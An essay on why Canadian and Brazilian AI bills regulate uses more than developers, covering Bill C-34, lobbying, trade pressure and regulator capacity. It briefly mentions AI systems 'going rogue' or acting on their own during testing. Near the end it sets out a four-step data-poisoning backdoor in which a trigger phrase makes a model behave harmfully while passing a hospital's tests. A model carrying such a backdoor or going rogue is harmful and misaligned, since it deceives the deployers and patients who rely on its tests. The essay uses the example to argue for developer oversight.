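Bill C-34 comes closest to addressing catastrophic misuse in its rules on terrorist content, which includes content that gives people the training or expertise to carry out an attack. The operator of a public chatbot would have a binding duty to take adequate measures to make it less likely that the chatbot gives, for example, a member of a terrorist group instructions for spreading a disease. This duty could apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

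But it depends on the answer being terrorist or violent extremist content. A chemistry student and a poisoner can ask the same question, and a plain technical answer does not encourage violence. The operator might argue that such an answer is not harmful content unless the user has revealed an extremist purpose, which someone planning a mass poisoning out of a personal grudge may not have.

The bill would also not address a model acting on its own during testing or the theft of a model's weights, because neither involves the public talking to a chatbot. Its requirement to report research might reveal some dangerous capabilities, but only if the operator had chosen to study them and the results concerned a regulated service.

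### What safety advocates asked for

In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, urged the Commons industry committee to pass AIDA quickly and to make developers register their most powerful systems with the government. Registration would have created a frontier category, which the amendments lacked. It would not have made the models safer by itself, but the government would have known which models existed and whom to ask about them.

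AI Governance & Safety Canada asked the same committee for duties that began during research and for an independent regulator. These changes would have helped address internal use, which section 7 mostly did not cover.

The debate over Bill C-34 has focused on harm to individual users. In June 2026, the group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, said platforms should have to recognise signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, direct the user to help and end the conversation, The Canadian Press reported. He thought such rules would probably have saved many lives. The agency also reported that Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI, is asking the court to order independent safety audits, which Bill C-34 does not require. An audit limited to conversations about self-harm would not test for dangerous capabilities, but it would add some outside scrutiny.

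### Canada's voluntary measures

In September 2023, the Canadian government introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, to apply until AIDA took effect. Signatories agree to assess foreseeable risks, including malicious use. They also agree to test their systems by attacking them, guard against cybersecurity risks and record incidents after release. For systems available to the public, the code calls for third-party audits before release. It therefore covers several parts of the six-part test more explicitly than the 2023 amendments did, but no regulator enforces it. Cohere was among the first signatories, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not.

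The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, described the government's newer measures in Vancouver on 10 November 2026 (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). He called the "alignment problem", in which an AI system "goes rogue" and does something its makers did not expect, a real concern. The domestic laws he listed would let people have their data deleted or deepfakes taken down, and would stop companies from using surveillance to set prices. He also mentioned a digital regulator with "teeth". None of these laws would require a developer to test whether its model is aligned.

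When asked about testing, Solomon pointed to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is receiving another C$50 million. The institute works on model testing, evaluation, release and incident reporting, and the government has a partnership with the United Kingdom to track alignment problems. The extra money should help Canada build expertise that any future regulator would need. But the institute has no statutory power to demand a model before release or to delay one that does badly in its tests, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

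The government is also funding Bengio's attempt to build an AI that is designed to be incapable of going rogue. Jäger describes the C$150 million as an investment by Canada and Germany, whereas The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) attributes the whole amount to Canada. If the project succeeds, developers elsewhere could adopt its methods, but they would not be required to.

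Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney have proposed an international Technology Stability Board, where countries would cooperate on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and the release of models. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Solomon discussed the board with G7 and G20 counterparts in September and said it would evaluate models before release. If the United States and China cooperated, such a board could do more about frontier models than any Canadian statute, because those two countries have direct authority over nearly all the developers.

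Both men compare the proposed board to the Financial Stability Board, and the comparison also shows the proposal's main weakness. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators and make recommendations, which are not binding. Those recommendations have an effect because its members have banking laws and supervisors to carry them out. If the new board recommended delaying a dangerous model, Canada would have no law on frontier models that would let it act on the advice, and Bill C-34 would not provide one.

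Ministers have begun to speak of the proposal with more urgency, but the board does not yet exist. In November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

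## Why these bills regulate uses more than developers

Canada and Brazil began with bills organised around uses, in 2022 and 2023 respectively. The Canadian government's November 2023 amendments and Senator Gomes's June 2024 draft then added duties for developers of general-purpose systems. Brazil's Senate later limited most of these duties to systems with systemic risk. In Canada, AIDA never became law, and Bill C-34 contains no duties on training a model. Several explanations for the emphasis on uses are plausible, but most fit only part of this history.

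### Early drafts and a European template

The Canadian government tabled AIDA in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (Martins, 2025) reports that the president of Brazil's Senate appointed the commission of jurists in February 2022 and received its report that December. The main foreign template at the time was the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, which sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models.

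Brazilian witnesses assumed that the EU had influenced their country's bill. The lawyer Luis Fernando Prado told senators that the bill was based on EU regulation, and that in some places Brazil had imported the obligations without the exceptions, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Borrowing also helps explain why duties on developers appeared later, because the EU added them to its own drafts in 2022 and 2023.

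The November 2024 text of Brazil's bill spread obligations more widely than the EU's AI Act, which places most of them on developers. Martins reports that the think tank ITS Rio analysed the text and found that more than half of its 56 obligations applied equally to developers, distributors and deployers.

Timing also cannot explain why the later bills focus on uses. Chile's government introduced a bill with no chapter on general-purpose models in May 2024, two months after the European Parliament had approved an AI Act that included one. The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

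### Countries that mostly buy AI

A government with few frontier developers at home encounters AI mainly through its use by hospitals, employers and ministries. In an interview published in *Q&A* (Nichols, 2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, compared spreading access to AI with bringing broadband to rural areas. He said the government's strategy was meant to let everyone benefit and to reduce the risks for everyone. In Brazil, Renan Gaya, an official responsible for public data infrastructure, told a Chamber hearing in September 2025 that the AI market was concentrated abroad, especially in the United States, according to a summary by Carneiro and Fernandes (2025).

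This explains what officials focus on, but not why they would spare foreign developers. A country with few developers of its own could regulate developers strictly at little cost to local companies. The EU has few frontier developers, and it has imposed some of the strictest duties on such developers. Brazil's Senate did something similar with copyright, since most of the companies that would have to pay to train frontier models on copyrighted work are foreign.

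Having a large AI developer at home can make a government more cautious about regulating. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told MPs in February 2024 that France did not support the EU's AI Act because it wanted to give its own industry a chance to flourish. Canada has Cohere to consider, while Brazil has no developer of comparable size.

### Laws about people whom someone has wronged

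Drafters in both countries built on anti-discrimination, consumer and data protection law. Cases under these laws usually start with an identifiable person, such as a rejected job applicant or a misled customer, and then turn to whoever made the decision. Sookman observed that most of Canada's initial list of high-impact uses concerned bias and discrimination, and thought human rights commissions should deal with those problems instead. According to openparliament.ca, another witness told MPs that the categories were mainly linked to "human-oriented use", and that AI in factories can also be dangerous.

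AIDA's definition of harm followed the same pattern. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone asked MPs to expand it to include intangible harms to individuals and communities (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2024). He pointed out that the EU's AI Act considers harm to the public interest and to a "plurality of persons".

However, older laws can also apply to developers. Brazil's data protection authority used one in July 2024 to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. The authority did not have to show that a bank or an employer had used the resulting model to treat anyone unfairly.

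In Canada, the constitution may even favour rules on developers. AIDA relied on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, which is why it was limited to international and interprovincial trade. The provinces regulate most employment and much of health care. Sookman warned that AIDA might intrude on provincial jurisdiction and noted that provinces already regulated many of the health-care systems on its list. A California company selling one model across Canada fits the federal trade power better than an Ontario employer using software to choose between two applicants. Drafters concerned mainly with jurisdiction would have had good reason to start with the developer.

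### What the companies told Canadian MPs

Four of the largest American technology companies asked Canada to focus its regulation on uses of AI. On 7 February 2024, their representatives appeared together before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which published the transcript as *Evidence Number 109* (2024).

Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, which sells access to its own models and those of other developers, said that risk depends on context and that rules work best when they target specific high-risk uses. She asked whether a police officer's autocorrect should count as high-impact because it helps write a traffic ticket. She added that a video call for a job interview may use AI to find a face and blur the background without deciding anything about the candidate.

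Google's Jeanette Patell wanted obligations to match the size and likelihood of harm in particular uses. Patell also asked MPs to consider what Canadians would lose if useful systems never reached them.

Microsoft's Amanda Craig proposed limiting AIDA's requirements to high-risk systems and uses, complaining that the bill would treat software for planning delivery routes like software for approving mortgages. The complaint fit other low-risk products, but the example is doubtful because a route planner built for one job would have been neither general-purpose nor high-impact.

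Curran objected more directly to the rules on general-purpose AI, saying they were not properly tailored to risk. Meta wanted Canada to follow the G7's voluntary code and the commitments companies had made to the White House. Curran described the original 2022 bill as "quite good and quite workable", because it left the details to regulations that Canada could align with other countries' rules. She said the government's amendments would commit Canada to a position before those countries had decided on theirs.

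Asked whether companies could comply, Curran said that large ones could afford to but might not launch some products in Canada. She also warned that overregulation would drive research such as Meta's out of the country, according to IT World Canada's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada*. Meta had an AI research laboratory in Montreal, which made the warning more credible. But the amendments applied to systems and models that companies made available, so closing the laboratory would not have released Meta from any duty on a product it offered Canadians.

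Cohere made the argument about context in more detail in its written submission. It said that risk depends on the intended use, the language and culture of the people using a system, and other local factors that a model developer does not know. Customers also train models further, which can change the risks. Cohere proposed that developers should mainly give deployers "appropriate support". This would have reduced its own duties, but it sells to businesses in many fields and would often know little about what its customers were building.

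The testimony shows that the companies wanted a use-based law, but AIDA's use-based design did not come from them. Representatives of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft said the government had not consulted them before it tabled the bill in 2022, and Patell said that to her knowledge it had not consulted Google. The government then moved away from a use-based design by adding duties on general-purpose systems. AIDA lapsed before MPs could vote on those duties.

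### Lobbying in Brazil

The evidence for industry influence is stronger in Brazil. In March 2024, a delegation including senators and the vice-president of the Senate's AI committee went to Washington and met US officials, think-tank staff and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Martins reports that after the trip, two of the senators submitted dozens of amendments that would have weakened the bill, some with identical wording. The identical wording suggests a common source but does not show who wrote the amendments.

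The companies mostly avoided campaigning in public. They had openly fought an earlier bill on online platforms, with a message on Google's Brazilian home page and a full-page newspaper advertisement from Meta, and this had damaged their reputations. Martins writes that this time sympathetic senators and experts from organisations the companies funded argued their case. Brazilian industry groups and data-centre executives joined them. An opinion article in Brasil de Fato adds that the government changed its position as its economic ministries entered the negotiations. The November text also lost most of its worker protections, which the national industry confederation had opposed.

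Some of the lobbying supported limited duties on models. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association, told the committee in September 2024 that governance measures should apply to advanced general-purpose models rather than all general-purpose systems. Lang accepted that such models could pose risks of their own and that their developers could take steps to reduce them. But Lang said requirements should cover only what a developer can reasonably address during design and development, because it cannot foresee every use.

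Industry groups had sought narrow duties on a few advanced models. The systemic-risk condition in the Senate's December text partly met that request, and the final bill contains hardly any tests that such a model must pass.

### Trade pressure from the United States

American companies have also used trade policy to oppose foreign digital rules. According to an Agência Pública article published by the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales (2026), the trade association CCIA published its priorities for the US Trade Representative (USTR) in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. CCIA's members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. The USTR's office lists other countries' trade barriers every year, partly based on such submissions.

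In October 2025, another business group, the National Foreign Trade Council, asked the office to include Brazil's AI bill. The council objected that the bill covered low-risk applications "instead of narrowly focusing on high-risk use cases" and did not clearly separate developers from deployers (NFTC, 2025). It called the copyright payments a tax on AI developers outside Brazil and criticised the ANPD's orders against technology firms.

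The first objection is inaccurate, since the bill's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems and systems that pose systemic risk. The second has some basis, because the bill defines developers and deployers separately but, as ITS Rio found, gives them many of the same duties. In any case, the group asked for a bill that regulated fewer uses and cost developers less.

The USTR's report came out on 31 March 2026 and devoted eight pages to Brazil. The Rio Times (2026) lists its main targets there as the state-run payment network Pix, a digital competition bill, taxes on small parcels and social media rules. The list does not include the AI bill. In *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”*, the consumer advocate St. Louis (2026) writes that the report named the EU's AI Act and the AI policies of five other jurisdictions worldwide. Most of those five entries concerned support for local AI industries,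 such as Japan's subsidies, rather than safety rules.

On 15 July 2026, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods after a year-long investigation. The grounds included digital trade, ethanol, deforestation, corruption and intellectual property. USTR complained that Brazil punished US technology companies for refusing to censor political speech, but did not mention the AI bill in the announcement.

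This pressure had a clearer effect in Canada. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and the Canadian government dropped the tax within days. At the February 2024 hearing, the four companies had told MPs that they preferred an internationally agreed approach to such taxes. The MP Brian Masse replied that Canadian parliamentarians visiting Washington had heard that the companies had been lobbying senators to oppose the tax.

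Trade pressure may therefore make officials reluctant to propose new duties on American developers, but it came too late to explain the main retreats. Brazil's Senate weakened its bill in December 2024, and AIDA died on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. Even after losing the dispute over the tax, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which covers American chatbots and carries penalties of billions of dollars for the largest companies.

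The Chamber of Deputies' handling of the two bills is another reason for doubt. The competition bill was on the USTR's list, and its rapporteur had discussed it with US embassy representatives while the two governments negotiated over trade (Correio da Manhã, 2025). The Chamber passed it anyway, while the AI bill remained stuck. When Hugo Motta postponed the AI vote in June 2026, Lins reported only domestic reasons.

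### Regulators with few experts

A government might also avoid imposing duties on models because it has nobody who can test them. Sookman saw no reason to believe that Canada's industry department had the knowledge or staff to regulate AI, and expected it to need many new employees. More recently, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance & Safety Canada told MPs that measures such as creating the Canadian AI Safety Institute were "baby steps", according to openparliament.ca.

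The shortage is real, but it is not clearly a reason to regulate uses rather than developers. Sookman complained that the department would have to understand an enormous variety of applications, from insurance to policing. A regulator of frontier models needs rarer skills but supervises only a handful of companies. Despite the shortage, the Canadian government also proposed outside assessments of general-purpose systems and power for the planned Commissioner to test models.

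### Leaving the job to Brussels and California

Most frontier developers want to sell in Europe and operate in California, so a smaller country might expect to benefit from the duties imposed there. Senator Marcos Pontes, vice-president of Brazil's AI committee, saw no reason to hurry, saying in a July 2024 hearing that Brazil could watch other countries, avoid their mistakes and copy what worked (Senado Federal, *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024).

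That argument supports copying foreign rules later, and copying the EU would mean adopting duties on models. The drafters also could not have relied on foreign duties, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 came only in August and September 2025, after the Canadian amendments had died and Brazil's Senate had finished its text. Reliance on foreign regulators is more plausible for Bill C-34, but it would be risky, because regulators in the EU and California do not have to share what they learn with the Canadian government.

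### Different causes at different stages

Timing and the European template best explain the first drafts. They also explain much of the expansion, because generative AI became popular while European legislators were writing duties for it. In Brazil, domestic lobbying and the opposition's concerns about speech largely explain why the bill was later weakened, though the EU's final text offered a ready model for some of the changes.

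Canada's retreat is harder to explain. After AIDA lapsed, a later government could have reintroduced AIDA's general-purpose provisions but did not. The government's focus on spreading AI probably contributed. Its experience with the digital services tax may have contributed too, although there is no direct evidence that trade pressure kept duties on developers out of Bill C-34. The bill's origins in social media policy and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge are enough to explain why it regulates chatbot services, but not why the government hasn't also proposed rules for the models.

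### The case for regulating uses

The argument that risk depends on context is largely right. Foster pointed out that the same computer-vision technology can be used for visual search or facial recognition, which carry very different risks. A developer can test whether its model describes photographs accurately, but it cannot decide in advance how many mistakes are acceptable, because an error that is a nuisance in a shopping app could lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

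Foster used the same reasoning to reject a federal registry of large generative models like the one Yoshua Bengio had proposed. In her view, a company can find out whether a model suits its purpose only by testing it with the company's own data. Such testing is useful to a company choosing software, but a registry is meant to inform the government.

Use-based rules also let governments rely on regulators who know the field. Sookman recommended a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which the health regulator would oversee medical AI and the financial regulator would oversee lending, each with some central support. The Central Bank of Brazil already knows what a fair loan decision looks like, though it would still have to learn about models. If the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, did the job instead, it would have to learn about lending as well.

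Regulating uses also helps smaller countries because the deployer is usually within their jurisdiction. A regulator in Brasília or Ottawa can inspect a local bank's records, fine it and order it to stop using a system. Use-based rules can also remain valid when technology changes. A ban on discriminatory lending, for example, applies whether the bank uses a spreadsheet or a language model. Pontes argued that a law cannot regulate a technology, only its results, because detailed technical rules soon become obsolete.

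### Where the case breaks down

Deployers often cannot see or fix the part of a model that causes a problem. Jim Balsillie, who helped build BlackBerry and later founded the Centre for Digital Rights, told the Commons committee that there was "no transparency" in how the large companies build their models, according to openparliament.ca. Balsillie did not support AIDA, which he thought could become the world's worst AI regulation, but the lack of transparency he described is a problem for any law that relies on these companies' customers to find faults.

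Data poisoning shows why a deployer's own tests may not be enough:

1. An attacker publishes documents that link an unusual phrase to harmful behaviour.
2. A developer collects the documents along with the rest of its training data.
3. The trained model behaves normally until somebody enters the phrase.
4. A hospital tests the model on thousands of its own patient records. None of them contains the phrase, so the model passes.

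The developer might not find the problem either, but it can check where its data came from, limit what it collects and examine the model's internal workings. A hospital that rents access through a programming interface cannot do any of these things.

Patricia Peck, a member of Brazil's national cybersecurity committee, raised this danger at the July 2024 hearing. She thought the bill was too detailed about specific technologies and applications but "very shallow" on the requirements a system should meet before release, above all for cybersecurity. Although Senator Pontes wanted to regulate only results, he agreed that developers should build in security from the beginning, a requirement that applies before anyone uses the system.

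Relying on deployers also duplicates work. Foster told MPs that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars. If 200 hospitals use the same model, each has to check how it behaves with local patients and procedures, but it makes little sense for each to check whether the developer handled its training data properly. The developer could do that once and share the results.

The burden also falls on the companies that governments most want to encourage. Sookman (2026) told a parliamentary committee in June that new AI-specific laws would slow the deployment of AI because organisations would have to assess whether each product complied. The warning is plausible, especially for use-based duties. A small clinic considering its first AI tool has much more reason to be deterred by an impact assessment than a frontier developer has to be deterred by a request for test results it already holds.

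Some risks, such as the theft of a model's weights, also arise before there is any deployer to regulate.

Despite these objections, use-based rules are still needed, because a developer cannot know that an employer will set an unfair cut-off score. The argument about context justifies giving deployers duties over what they control, but the objections show that it also justifies giving developers duties over training data, model testing and the security of model weights.

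### What middle powers could do

Curran told MPs that Canada was a relatively small market and should at least not exceed EU standards. She was right that developers might delay products instead of preparing separate tests for Canada, but this argument is much weaker against a law that requires only what the EU already requires. Companies that call for rules to work across borders would have little reason to object to sending the Canadian government a copy of a document they had written for the EU. Canada would then no longer have to depend on European officials to share what they know.

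Brazil has more bargaining power than its lack of frontier developers suggests. When it announced its tariff, USTR called Brazil an important market with more than 210 million consumers. But that power is limited, because the same announcement showed how the United States can retaliate. The United States would find it harder to single out one country if several acted together, which is a practical reason for the international board that Canada has proposed.

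The Brazilian scholars Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) argue that Brazil should combine legal certainty with public support for science and technology, rather than copy Europe or Texas. Laura Schertel Mendes was the rapporteur of the commission of jurists that wrote the first version of Brazil's bill. Their approach would help Brazil train people who can judge a developer's tests, regardless of who requires the tests, but it would not by itself give the ANPD a right to see them.

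Bengio, who has urged Canada to join international agreements on AI, disputes the idea that a country must choose between regulation and an AI industry. When an MP asked him whether Europe's strict model was a good one, given that the large companies do more of their AI development in the United States, he answered that he did not think there was "any cause and effect relationship" (openparliament.ca). Canada's experience is consistent with his answer, since it has never had a general AI law and nearly all the frontier developers are still elsewhere.
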